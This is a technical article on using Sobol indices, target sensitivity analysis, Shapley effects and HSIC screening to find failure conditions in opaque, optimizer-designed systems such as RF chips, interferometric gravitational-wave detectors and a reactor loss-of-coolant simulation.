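# Global sensitivity analysis and surrogate models for finding failures in opaque designs

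## What a hazard analysis needs to know about an opaque design

An opaque design is one whose behavior people can observe but whose working principles reviewers cannot trace. Optimizers, evolutionary searches and trained neural networks all produce such designs. Each generates or adjusts many candidates and keeps whatever scores best, and the score usually doesn't depend on whether people can explain the design.

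A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, with their causes and consequences. Engineers carry one out before a chemical plant, an aircraft or a reactor goes into service, and the usual techniques rely on someone involved knowing how the system works. Nobody knows how an opaque design works, but reviewers can still experiment by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, then infer when the design will fail. How far such experiments can replace the missing knowledge depends on what a hazard analysis uses that knowledge for.

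### Designs that their makers could not explain

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Engineers have traditionally laid them out by hand, starting from a library of familiar circuits. In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University described wireless circuits designed by deep learning systems. The circuits combine standard electronics with antennas, resonators and signal splitters of irregular, random-looking shape. Kaushik Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". According to the university's release, republished by SciTechDaily, the system also produces faulty arrangements that human designers have to correct.

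*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, designs chips without machine learning. He divides a chip layout into a three-dimensional grid of pixels across as many as seven metal layers. His program starts from a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at a random pixel, runs a full simulation of the circuit, and keeps the change if performance improves. A commercial foundry has fabricated the designs as working chips. Neither Chenna nor his supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, has an explanation for why the geometries work. In one amplifier, every stage looks wrong by textbook standards, yet the stages together reach a performance that conventional designs have not.

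Makers of unusual designs have some reason to play up the strangeness. In August 2026, the team behind three photonic chip components, which handle light instead of electric current, called its designs "beyond human intuition" in Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'*. The phrase makes the designs sound more puzzling than they are. Chenna's simulator uses ordinary physics, which nobody disputes, to compute how each layout will behave. But Chenna and Hashemi lack an explanation, short enough to reason with, of why one layout does better than another.

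Sometimes the explanation of how a design works comes only after the design. A gravitational-wave detector such as LIGO sends laser light down arms several kilometers long and measures minute changes in their length. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, replaced the human-designed layout with a general template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 187 adjustable parameters in its three-by-three version. In about 1.5 million processor-hours, an optimizer found at least 50 layouts that outperformed, in simulation, a planned next-generation LIGO design whose parameters the team had also optimized. Rana Adhikari recalls in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people could not understand the first outputs, and that it took months to work out what one of the designs was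 doing.

The team simplified the design partly by experiment. It set each optical element in turn to its maximum or minimum transmission, reran the simulation, and kept the new setting if the detector's sensitivity hardly changed. Most of the lasers turned out to be unnecessary. The physicists could recognize known devices in what remained, including a filter cavity that resembles an older, published proposal for reducing quantum noise. But for the detector designed to observe the aftermath of neutron star mergers, the team gave up half the sensitivity to get a layout it could explain. The simpler detector is therefore a different machine from the one the optimizer found, and a hazard analysis of it would not automatically hold for the original.

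*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), by Mario Krenn and Champion, considers what it means to understand such a design. It takes up a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without doing the exact calculation. Krenn and Champion contrast this with an oracle that predicts every experiment correctly but explains nothing. By their account, it usually takes weeks to understand a computer-designed experiment, although a later program of Krenn's prunes its solutions so much that physicists can often understand them at once. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn still expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, but hopes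 for tools that break them into manageable pieces.

The de Regt criterion fits the work of a safety reviewer well. A reviewer who asks what happens if a pump stops wants to know the consequence without building the plant and stopping the pump. With an opaque design, the reviewer has to run the calculation or the test every time.

### What three standard techniques take for granted

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. The analysts list every component and each way it can fail, such as a valve sticking open or a resistor burning out. They trace the effect of each failure on the neighboring parts and then on the whole system, and rank the results by severity and often by likelihood. The method assumes parts with identifiable functions, experience of how such parts fail, and a causal path that somebody can follow from part to system. In Chenna's chips the natural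 parts are pixels. An analyst could list them and simulate the loss of each one, since Chenna's program already does much the same when it flips a pixel. Combinations of faults are harder because they require many more simulations. Gruet gives 10<sup>324</sup> as the number of possible layouts for a single component, which corresponds to about 1,076 pixels if each is either metal or empty. At an assumed one minute per simulation, all the single faults would take 18 hours, all the pairs about 400 days, and all the triples nearly 400 years.

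Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team divides the plant into sections, states what each section should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For "no flow" in a cooling line, the team looks for causes (a closed valve, a failed pump), consequences and existing safeguards. The technique needs a stated intention for every section and a team that knows enough to connect each deviation to its causes and consequences. One of the computer-designed detectors has an extra three-kilometer ring in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. Adhikari's team eventually concluded that the ring probably serves to reduce quantum noise. Before that, a HAZOP team could have written down "less light in the ring" but could not have worked out the causes or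 consequences.

Fault tree analysis starts from a harm and works down to its causes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook*, a standard reference since 1981, classes it as a deductive method. The analyst names an undesired event, asks what could immediately cause it, asks the same about each cause, and stops at basic events such as the failure of one component. The resulting diagram, called a fault tree, uses AND and OR gates to show which combinations of events cause the failure. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause it. If a reactor loses cooling when the power fails or when pumps A and B both fail, the tree has two minimal cut sets, which are the power failure alone and the failure of both pumps. Given a probability for each basic event, the analyst can compute the probability of the undesired event. But at every gate the analyst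 must already know what the causes are and whether one is enough or several must occur together.

According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied for years on FMEA and other qualitative methods after an early calculation produced a discouragingly low probability of mission success. It took a serious interest in fault trees only after the Challenger accident of 1986. The choice of method matters for opaque designs because FMEA ordinarily considers failures one at a time, while a fault tree can represent combinations of failures.

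None of the three techniques strictly requires anyone to know why a design works. Their tables and diagrams consist of conditional statements about what follows if something happens. Analysts normally derive these statements from an understanding of the mechanism, but they could also get them from experiments. Krenn and Champion's oracle could complete the whole "effects" column of an FMEA. Analysts would still have to find the right questions to ask it, which is most of what a search for hazards involves.

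### The design as a function

To plan such experiments, analysts treat the design as a function from inputs to outputs, *y* = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>d</sub>), and ignore what happens in between. The inputs can include operating conditions such as temperature and supply voltage, manufacturing tolerances, and internal faults, coded as 1 for a broken part and 0 for a working one. The output is a quantity that matters for safety. If the design fails whenever *y* exceeds a limit *c*, the failure region is the set of input combinations *F* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) > *c*}. The failure probability is the chance that inputs drawn from a stated distribution fall in that region.

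Both *c* and the distribution must come from outside the experiment. Choosing *c* requires knowing what the design is for and what is next to it, because an amplifier that loses a tenth of its gain is a nuisance in a phone and possibly a hazard in a car's radar. The distribution matters because the same failure region can be negligible in a temperate climate and alarming in a desert. Inputs that nobody thought to include do not appear in *f*.

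Within those limits, experiments might recover five things.

1. Which inputs matter. An FMEA team can use this to decide which faults deserve close study, and a HAZOP team to decide which deviations to pursue. It also guides screening, which means discarding inputs that appear to have no influence before a detailed study. Screening has an obvious danger, since an input can be idle across the normal range and decisive close to a failure.

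2. Which inputs act together. An interaction is an effect of two or more inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects. If an amplifier tolerates heat and tolerates low voltage but shuts down under both, the pair belongs under an AND gate. This is the information that an analyst needs to draw the gates of a fault tree and read off its minimal cut sets.

3. Where the failure boundary lies. A HAZOP team that has written "more temperature" still has to say how much more before anyone can set an alarm or an operating limit. Together with a distribution of the inputs, the boundary also gives the failure probability, which the team needs when it ranks risks.

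4. How many separate failure regions there are. Two disconnected regions usually mean two different ways to fail, each with its own branch under an OR gate near the top of the fault tree. The count bears on whether the search for hazards is complete. A team can map one region to three decimal places and miss another entirely, if the other lies in an unprobed region, a part of the input space in which nobody made a run or a test.

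5. How behavior depends on past inputs. Opening two valves may be safe in one order and dangerous in the other, and an ordinary AND gate takes no account of order. HAZOP teams meet this problem when they go through start-up, shutdown and recovery procedures step by step. For a design with memory, the input *x* has to stand for a whole history and not a single setting, which makes the space to search far larger.

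Three families of methods address these items. One is sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over their ranges and calculates how much of the variation in the output each input accounts for. Its variance-based form uses Sobol indices to separate the effect of an input alone from its effect in combination with others.

A surrogate model is a fast-to-compute function that analysts fit to a limited number of runs of the real system or its simulator and then use in its place. Some kinds, such as Gaussian processes, also estimate their own error at every untried point. Surrogates can be much faster than the simulations they replace. *Cross‐scale Material‐Structure Synergy for 2D Metamaterials* reports that, in the design of patterned electromagnetic surfaces, neural networks fitted to full simulations predict the response of a new layout in milliseconds.

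System identification uses a system's recorded inputs and outputs to build a model of how the system changes over time. It suits controllers, communication software and other designs in which the same input can produce different outputs depending on what came before.

### Experiments on the design and experiments on a simulator

Any of these methods can use data from the design itself or from a simulator. Many of the published studies use a simulator because runs take few resources and nothing breaks. A simulator also permits experiments that no laboratory could perform. To find out what the pressure of light on the mirrors contributed to their supernova detector, Krenn and colleagues gave every mirror an infinite mass in software and compared the two versions. With light pressure, the signal was about a thousand times stronger, while the quantum noise rose only a little. The comparison identified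 light pressure as a cause of the stronger signal, whereas most input-output records cannot identify causes.

But a simulator can only show what it contains, and the same project ran into this limit twice. The program scored each candidate at 100 frequencies across the target range. When the team used fewer, the optimizer found what Krenn and colleagues call pathological solutions. These detectors had very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies the program checked, and were presumably of little use between them. A reviewer who tested such a detector only at those frequencies would have judged it excellent.

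The other problem was thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. The main comparisons in the search did not include it. The team calculated it only after simplifying the designs, and found it unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. No sensitivity analysis of the original simulation could have revealed this, because that simulation did not include thermal noise. The team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized again. It still plans to account for higher-order optical modes and heat distortion of the mirrors.

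A surrogate model fitted to simulator runs has the same omissions as the simulator, plus any error the fit introduces. Krenn and colleagues suggest using neural-network surrogates to reduce the computation their search needs. The optimizer would then be using an approximation of a simulator that itself only approximates the physical optics.

Tests on hardware can reveal physical effects that a simulator leaves out. A circuit that evolved on a physical chip in the 1990s exploited properties of the chip that an ordinary circuit simulator would have omitted. But hardware tests are slow, may destroy the specimen, and cover one copy of the design at a time, and many internal quantities cannot be probed. A successful test also provides little evidence about how the design behaves under other conditions. For example, a computer search by Krenn's group found a new way to entangle particles that had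 never met, which Krenn at first felt sure was wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University built the experiment in December 2024 and it worked as intended. This showed that the design works, but a hazard analyst would also need to know how far each component could drift before the design stopped working, which one successful run cannot show.

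## A three-way failure worked by hand with Sobol indices

Varying a design's inputs one at a time can miss a failure completely. For example, an invented design has ten independent inputs, *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X*<sub>10</sub>, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It fails exactly when *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> all exceed 0.9. These three inputs could stand for temperature, load and humidity, each rescaled so that 1 is the highest value in service. Let *F* equal 1 if the design fails and 0 if it does not. Each of the three inputs exceeds 0.9 with probability 0.1, so the failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

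A fault tree would show this failure as an AND gate with three events under it. Reviewers who did not know that might set every input to 0.5 and push each in turn to its extremes. This would not trigger the failure, and neither would pushing the inputs in pairs. Variance-based sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs at once, so it can reach three-way combinations like this one.

### Splitting the variance

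The method goes back to work by the mathematician Ilya Sobol' in the early 1990s. It writes the output as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term for all *d* inputs:

*Y* = *f*<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>i</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>ij</sub> + … + *f*<sub>12…d</sub>

The constant *f*<sub>0</sub> is the average output. The term *f*<sub>i</sub> = E[*Y*|*X*<sub>i</sub>] − *f*<sub>0</sub> is how much knowing *X*<sub>i</sub> shifts the expected output. The pair term *f*<sub>ij</sub> = E[*Y*|*X*<sub>i</sub>, *X*<sub>j</sub>] − *f*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>j</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub> is the shift from knowing both inputs, minus their two separate shifts.

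Each of these terms averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Of any two different terms, at least one contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input makes their product zero. The cross-products therefore vanish when the analyst squares the sum, and the variances add up:

V(*Y*) = Σ V<sub>i</sub> + Σ V<sub>ij</sub> + … + V<sub>12…d</sub>

Dividing each piece by V(*Y*) gives the Sobol indices, which sum to 1. The first-order index is the share of output variance that one input explains alone:

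*S*<sub>i</sub> = V(E[*Y*|*X*<sub>i</sub>]) / V(*Y*)

The total-order index is the share that involves the input, alone or through interactions. It equals the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except *X*<sub>i</sub> (written *X*<sub>~i</sub>):

*S*<sub>Ti</sub> = E[V(*Y*|*X*<sub>~i</sub>)] / V(*Y*) = 1 − V(E[*Y*|*X*<sub>~i</sub>]) / V(*Y*)

Papaioannou and Straub (2021) explain in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity analysis and the FORM α-factors* that the two indices have different uses. An input with a high first-order index is worth measuring more accurately. If an input's total-order index is near zero, the analyst can fix that input at some value without much effect on the result, so the total-order index is the right one for screening.

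For the invented design, a little algebra gives every index exactly. Let *I*<sub>1</sub> equal 1 when *X*<sub>1</sub> exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and write it as 0.1 + *J*<sub>1</sub>, where *J*<sub>1</sub> has mean zero and variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Do the same for the other two inputs. Failure requires all three conditions, so

*F* = (0.1 + *J*<sub>1</sub>)(0.1 + *J*<sub>2</sub>)(0.1 + *J*<sub>3</sub>)

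Multiplying out the brackets gives the constant 0.001 and seven further terms, which are the terms of the decomposition.

| Terms | Number | Variance of each | Joint share of V(*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, such as 0.01 *J*<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 0.000009 | 2.7% |
| Two inputs, such as 0.1 *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 0.000081 | 24.3% |
| Three inputs, *J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 0.000729 | 73.0% |

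The variances add up to 0.000999, matching the formula *p*(1 − *p*) for the variance of a 0-or-1 variable with *p* = 0.001. Each of the three inputs has a first-order index of 0.000009 / 0.000999 = 0.009. Knowing that the temperature is high raises the chance of failure only from 0.001 to 0.01, so temperature alone explains very little of the variance.

To calculate the total-order index of *X*<sub>1</sub>, suppose the analyst knows all the other inputs. *X*<sub>1</sub> still matters only if *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> both exceed 0.9, which has probability 0.01, and the remaining variance is then 0.09. The index is 0.01 × 0.09 / 0.000999 = 0.90. The first-order index is only 0.009, so *X*<sub>1</sub> acts almost entirely in combination with other inputs. The seven remaining inputs have indices of zero.

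### Estimating the indices from runs

Nobody can do this algebra for a real design, so analysts estimate the indices from runs. They draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with *N* rows and *d* columns. For each input, they make another table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the same column from B. Then they run the design on every row of all *d* + 2 tables.

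One table is A with only the *X*<sub>1</sub> column changed, so any difference between the outputs of matching rows in the two tables is due to *X*<sub>1</sub>. *Saltelli Algorithm* gives a formula from a 1999 paper by M. J. W. Jansen, in which half the average squared difference estimates E[V(*Y*|*X*<sub>~1</sub>)], the numerator of the total-order index. The first-order index comes from comparing the same table with B, with which it shares only the *X*<sub>1</sub> column.

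The whole study takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs. With *N* = 1,000, ten inputs need 12,000 runs and a hundred inputs need 102,000, or about 71 days of computing at one minute per run.

Even 12,000 runs give a poor estimate here. Changing *X*<sub>1</sub> alters *F* only if *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> both exceed 0.9 and exactly one of the two *X*<sub>1</sub> values does. The probability of this is 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018, so the analyst can expect about two such rows in 1,000. There is a 0.17 probability of getting none, in which case the calculation shows no effect for an input whose true total-order index is 0.90.

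### How screening discards the cause of the failure

Now suppose the reviewers measure an output *Y* = *X*<sub>4</sub> + *F* instead of failure itself. *Y* could be an error signal that rises steadily with the supply voltage *X*<sub>4</sub> and jumps by 1 when the design fails.

A uniform input has variance 1/12, or 0.0833, so V(*Y*) = 0.0833 + 0.0010 = 0.0843. The numerator for *X*<sub>1</sub> is unchanged, so its total-order index falls to 0.0009 / 0.0843 = 0.011. The supply voltage has an index of 0.988. If the reviewers discard every input with an index below 5%, a cutoff that looks cautious, they keep the voltage and drop the other nine inputs. If they then hold those nine at 0.5 in the detailed study, no run can produce a failure.

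This would happen even with perfect estimates of the indices. The failure moves the output by a large amount once in a thousand runs, while the voltage moves it in every run, and variance averages over all runs. The jump at failure would have to be 2.2 times the whole range of the voltage effect to pass the 5% cutoff.

The individual runs contain more information than their average. In about two of the 1,000 row pairs for *X*<sub>1</sub>, the output changes by a full unit, say from 0.4 to 1.4, when only the temperature changes. Looking at the largest differences before averaging them gives reviewers a good chance of noticing this and takes no extra runs.

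### Analyzing the failure instead of the output

A more systematic remedy is target sensitivity analysis, which examines whether failure occurs rather than the output's value. Raguet and Marrel (2018) named the approach in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, but trace the idea to environmental modeling in 1980. In the simplest form, the analyst replaces each output with 1 if it lies in the critical range and 0 otherwise, then calculates the indices as usual. The first-order index becomes V(P(*F*|*X*<sub>i</sub>)) / [*p*(1 − *p*)], where P(*F*|*X*<sub>i</sub>) is the chance of failure given the value of *X*<sub>i</sub> and *p* is the overall chance of failure.

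In the example, *Y* exceeds 1 only when the design fails, so applying a limit of *c* = 1 to *Y* recovers *F*. The total-order index of *X*<sub>1</sub> rises from 0.011 to 0.90, and that of the supply voltage drops to zero. The reviewers can recode the outputs they already have, but they must know the limit.

Raguet and Marrel distinguish target sensitivity analysis from conditional sensitivity analysis, which covers only what happens inside the critical range. Among failed runs of the example, *Y* = 1 + *X*<sub>4</sub>, so the supply voltage accounts for all the variation and temperature for none. Conditional analysis would suit a team that wants to limit how bad a failure gets, while target analysis would suit one that wants to prevent it.

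Target indices can also help distinguish AND gates from OR gates in a fault tree. If any one of the three conditions were enough to cause failure, each input would have a first-order index of 0.30, and their first-order effects would together explain 90% of the variance. With the AND gate, these effects explain 2.7%. But a wide gap between first-order and total-order indices is weak evidence of an AND gate when failures are rare. Papaioannou and Straub give a case where failure occurs when a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs passes a limit. One input accounts for 90% of the variance of the sum, which has no interactions. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that input's first-order index for failure is only 0.31, while its total-order index is close to 1. The sum usually reaches extreme values only when the smaller inputs also contribute, and the cutoff at the limit turns this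 joint contribution into an interaction.

The indices also leave out which values of an input are dangerous, as Raguet and Marrel note. A HAZOP team would learn that temperature matters but not whether to write "more" or "less" beside it. The failed runs themselves can supply this. In Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, the standard estimators often converge too slowly to be affordable for rare failures, and the alternative is to compare the distribution of an input among failures with its distribution overall. By Bayes' rule,

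P(*F*|*X*<sub>i</sub>) = *p* × (density of *X*<sub>i</sub> among failures) / (density of *X*<sub>i</sub> overall)

In the example, *X*<sub>1</sub> is ten times as dense between 0.9 and 1 among failures as it is overall, so the failure probability in that range is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, as before. A few failures are enough to show the pattern, since the chance that an irrelevant input lands in its top tenth in all of five failures is 1 in 100,000. But with an overall failure probability of 0.001, the reviewers need about 5,000 random runs to collect five failures.

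Raguet and Marrel themselves favor broader measures of statistical dependence, including the kernel tests that come up with the reactor accident simulation below.

### Dependent inputs and Shapley effects

Everything above assumes independent inputs, but temperature and humidity often rise and fall together. The variance then includes covariances between the terms of the decomposition, and there is no unique way to divide these among the inputs.

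Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, deal with this using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Players join a group one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in the group's gain, averaged over all joining orders. Here the players are inputs, and a group's gain is the share of V(*F*) that its members jointly explain. The resulting target Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, whether or not the inputs are dependent.

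In the example, *X*<sub>1</sub> adds 0.009 if it joins before *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub>, 0.090 if it joins between them, and 0.901 if it joins after both. The average is one third. For independent inputs the same number comes from splitting each interaction equally among its members:

Sh<sub>1</sub> = *S*<sub>1</sub> + ½*S*<sub>12</sub> + ½*S*<sub>13</sub> + ⅓*S*<sub>123</sub> = 0.009 + 0.041 + 0.041 + 0.243 = 0.33

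Three inputs under an OR gate would also have Shapley effects of one third each, which is a drawback for a hazard analysis. Il Idrissi and colleagues similarly show that, for a sum of three identical normal inputs, the Shapley effects stay at one third for every failure limit, while the Sobol indices shift toward the three-way interaction as failure gets rarer. An analyst who reports only Shapley effects loses the evidence about which gate joins the inputs.

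An input with no effect on the design can also receive a share if it is correlated with one that has an effect. Suppose the records include a gauge that always reads the same as *X*<sub>1</sub>. The gauge and *X*<sub>1</sub> then get 9% each, and *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> rise to 41% each, although the design has not changed. Il Idrissi and colleagues advise analysts to check for correlations and remove such inputs beforehand, but reviewers of an opaque design may not know which inputs those are. If they can experiment, they can hold the temperature constant, feed in a false gauge reading, and see whether the output changes.

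In the most direct method of calculation, the number of runs grows with the number of possible orders of the inputs, which is 3.6 million for ten inputs. Another method needs fewer runs because it reuses existing ones, treating the nearest ones as if they were exact repeats. Il Idrissi and colleagues applied it to a simplified model of a river with a dike, using 200,000 runs and a flood probability of 0.0045. River flow accounted for 24% of the influence on flooding, bed friction for 23%, the downstream level for 17%, and the other three inputs for about 12% each. Friction mattered much more than in earlier studies of the water level itself.

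One of the inputs with a share of about 12% is the length of the river stretch, which varies by at most 10 meters in 5,000. By the model's formula, this changes the water level by two or three millimeters. Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the larger shares of the minor inputs to interactions. The estimation method seems a likelier cause, at least for the length, because the nearest available run also differs slightly in flow and friction. Near the flood limit, these small differences can change the outcome.

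In *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022) found that the plain sampling estimates need too many runs when failures are rare. They use importance sampling, which draws more runs near the failure region and corrects for the oversampling with weights. This works well once a reliability study has located the region.

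### The parity function

The three-way failure shows up weakly in the lower-order indices, since each input alone explains 0.9% of the variance. A parity failure, where the design fails if an odd number of *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub> exceed 0.5, doesn't show up in them at all. The probability of failure is still one half when *X*<sub>1</sub> is known, or when both *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are. Every first-order and second-order index is therefore zero, and the three-way term holds all the variance. Comparing failed runs with the rest, one input at a time, also shows no difference.

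Total-order indices do detect parity, because each of the three inputs has an index of 1. If the reviewers can choose their runs, parity is easier to find than the AND gate, since moving any one input across 0.5 always changes the outcome. Parity is hard to find when they have only a record of past operation and cannot change one input at a time.

Reviewers then have to test groups of inputs. With 100 inputs, the 100 single inputs and 4,950 pairs show nothing, which leaves 161,700 triples to test. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 8,000 of them by chance, so the record also has to be long enough to support a much stricter test. If four inputs combine, there are 3.9 million groups to test. Whether reviewers need to look that far depends on how many conditions combine in real failures, which they would have to learn from accident and fault records.

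### Runs that never reach the failure region

All these calculations need at least one failure in the data. The chance that *n* independent random runs all miss a failure region of probability *p* is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For the three-way failure, this chance is 0.999<sup>1000</sup> = 0.37 with 1,000 runs and 0.05 with 3,000. If every run misses the region, the recorded *F* is always 0 and has no variance to divide. The recorded values of *Y* are then identical to those of a design that depends only on the supply voltage and never fails, so neither target indices nor Shapley effects can reveal the failure.

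A Sobol study of 12,000 runs is less likely to find the failure than 12,000 independent runs, because most of its runs repeat earlier values of *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> and *X*<sub>3</sub>. It misses the failure with probability 0.009, compared with 0.000006 for the independent runs.

The reviewers can find the failure with far fewer runs if they guess correctly where to look. If they set each input at random to 0.05 or 0.95, one run in eight fails, and 23 such runs are about as likely to find a failure as 3,000 ordinary ones. But if the design failed when the three inputs all lay between 0.45 and 0.55, its failure probability would be the same and these extreme settings would never reveal it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes software failures more to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" than to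 high levels of some identifiable stress. The same may well be true of many opaque designs.

### What failure-free tests can establish

Reviewers who see no failures in *n* tests can still put an upper limit on the failure probability, *p*. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, and setting this to 0.05 gives a limit of *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the reviewers can claim with 95% confidence that the design fails fewer than 3 times in 1,000. This holds only if they draw the tests independently from the conditions of actual use.

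This is far from enough for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a computer that may fail with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first one fails would still take 114 years.

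Redundancy is the usual way to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two of them fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify that the programs fail independently. A century of testing would probably not reveal joint failures that occur once in 10 million hours, yet these could be a thousand times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. The joint failure of two versions is an interaction, and its probability has to be measured directly.

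Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. To claim a median life of a billion hours, that observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours. Anyone who claims more than the tests support is relying on prior belief, which needs its own justification. In conventional engineering, that justification can come from simple designs, well-understood theory and small changes to earlier products with good records. An optimizer that produces an unfamiliar layout in one step provides little of this, so confidence in an opaque design has to depend more on test results than confidence in an ordinary one.

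Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-to-one target takes only 16 days. They set such systems aside because real-time controllers handle many inputs per second.

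Engineers can also require less reliability from the design. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure. Separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection.

Faster computers have also made more tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, gives the requirement for the protection system of a proposed British reactor as at most one failure in a billion demands. Showing this takes 3 billion tests without a failure, which a thousand computers could simulate in three and a half days at a tenth of a second per test. Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has moved the limit on what testing can show, and they deny ever having set a fixed one. They add that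 the main doubts are then whether the simulated environment is faithful and whether the program that judges each result can be trusted.

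## A reactor accident simulation with about a hundred inputs

In *Statistical identification of penalizing configurations in high-dimensional thermal-hydraulic numerical experiments*, Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2020) looked for the conditions under which a pipe break in a nuclear reactor heats the fuel most. Their method, ICSCREAM, combines screening with a surrogate model. The study is probably the strongest case for using these methods in a hazard analysis.

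The reactor is only a partly opaque design. Engineers wrote the equations that the simulator solves, but nobody can tell from the equations alone which combination of about a hundred inputs produces the hottest fuel. ICSCREAM uses only recorded inputs and outputs, as reviewers of an opaque design would have to, and physicists can then check the results.

### The accident and the data

In a pressurized water reactor, pumps circulate water to carry heat away from the core. If a pipe breaks, water escapes and the metal cladding around the fuel can overheat. CATHARE2, a program developed by French nuclear organizations, simulates the flow of water and steam and calculates the peak cladding temperature. One run takes more than an hour, according to *Statistical approaches in nuclear safety problems* (Marrel, 2022).

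The team had two sets of runs, 889 with 96 inputs and 1,000 with 97 inputs. Most of the inputs are starting conditions or coefficients in the physical models, such as the friction between steam and water in the core. Engineers have probability distributions for these from data, experiments or expert judgment. The remaining inputs describe the accident scenario. Engineers know only a range for each of them, and the safety analysis has to assume the worst value in that range, which nobody knows in advance. The first set has two scenario inputs, the size of the break (3 to 4.2 inches) and when the main pumps stop, and the second set has ten.

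The team wanted to find the worst scenario values while allowing for the uncertainty in everything else. They counted a run as critical if its temperature was in the highest tenth, above 673.18 °C in the first set and above 671.85 °C in the second.

The team could not order any further runs. A Sobol study of 96 inputs with *N* = 1,000 would have needed 98,000 runs, or about 11 years of computing on one processor.

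### Testing each input for dependence

For screening, the team used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether runs with similar values of an input also tend to have similar outputs. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two values. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2λ²)

which equals 1 when the values are the same and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width λ is usually the standard deviation of the variable.

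To estimate the HSIC of one input, the analyst fills an 889-by-889 table with the similarity between the input's values in every pair of runs, and a second table with the similarity between the temperatures. The analyst then centers both tables so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies them entry by entry, and averages the products. If the input is unrelated to the temperature, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the input and output are independent, so the test can detect a U-shaped or wavy relation that an ordinary correlation would miss.

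An estimate from a limited sample is never exactly zero, so the analyst needs to know how large it could get by chance. One way to find out is to shuffle the temperatures among the runs many times, which destroys any real connection, and recalculate the HSIC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Inputs with a p-value below a cutoff pass the screening, and the team ranks them from lowest p-value to highest.

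The whole procedure uses a single random sample. Marrel and colleagues estimate that it needs a few hundred runs, compared with tens of thousands for Sobol indices. The number of runs needed does not grow as inputs are added.

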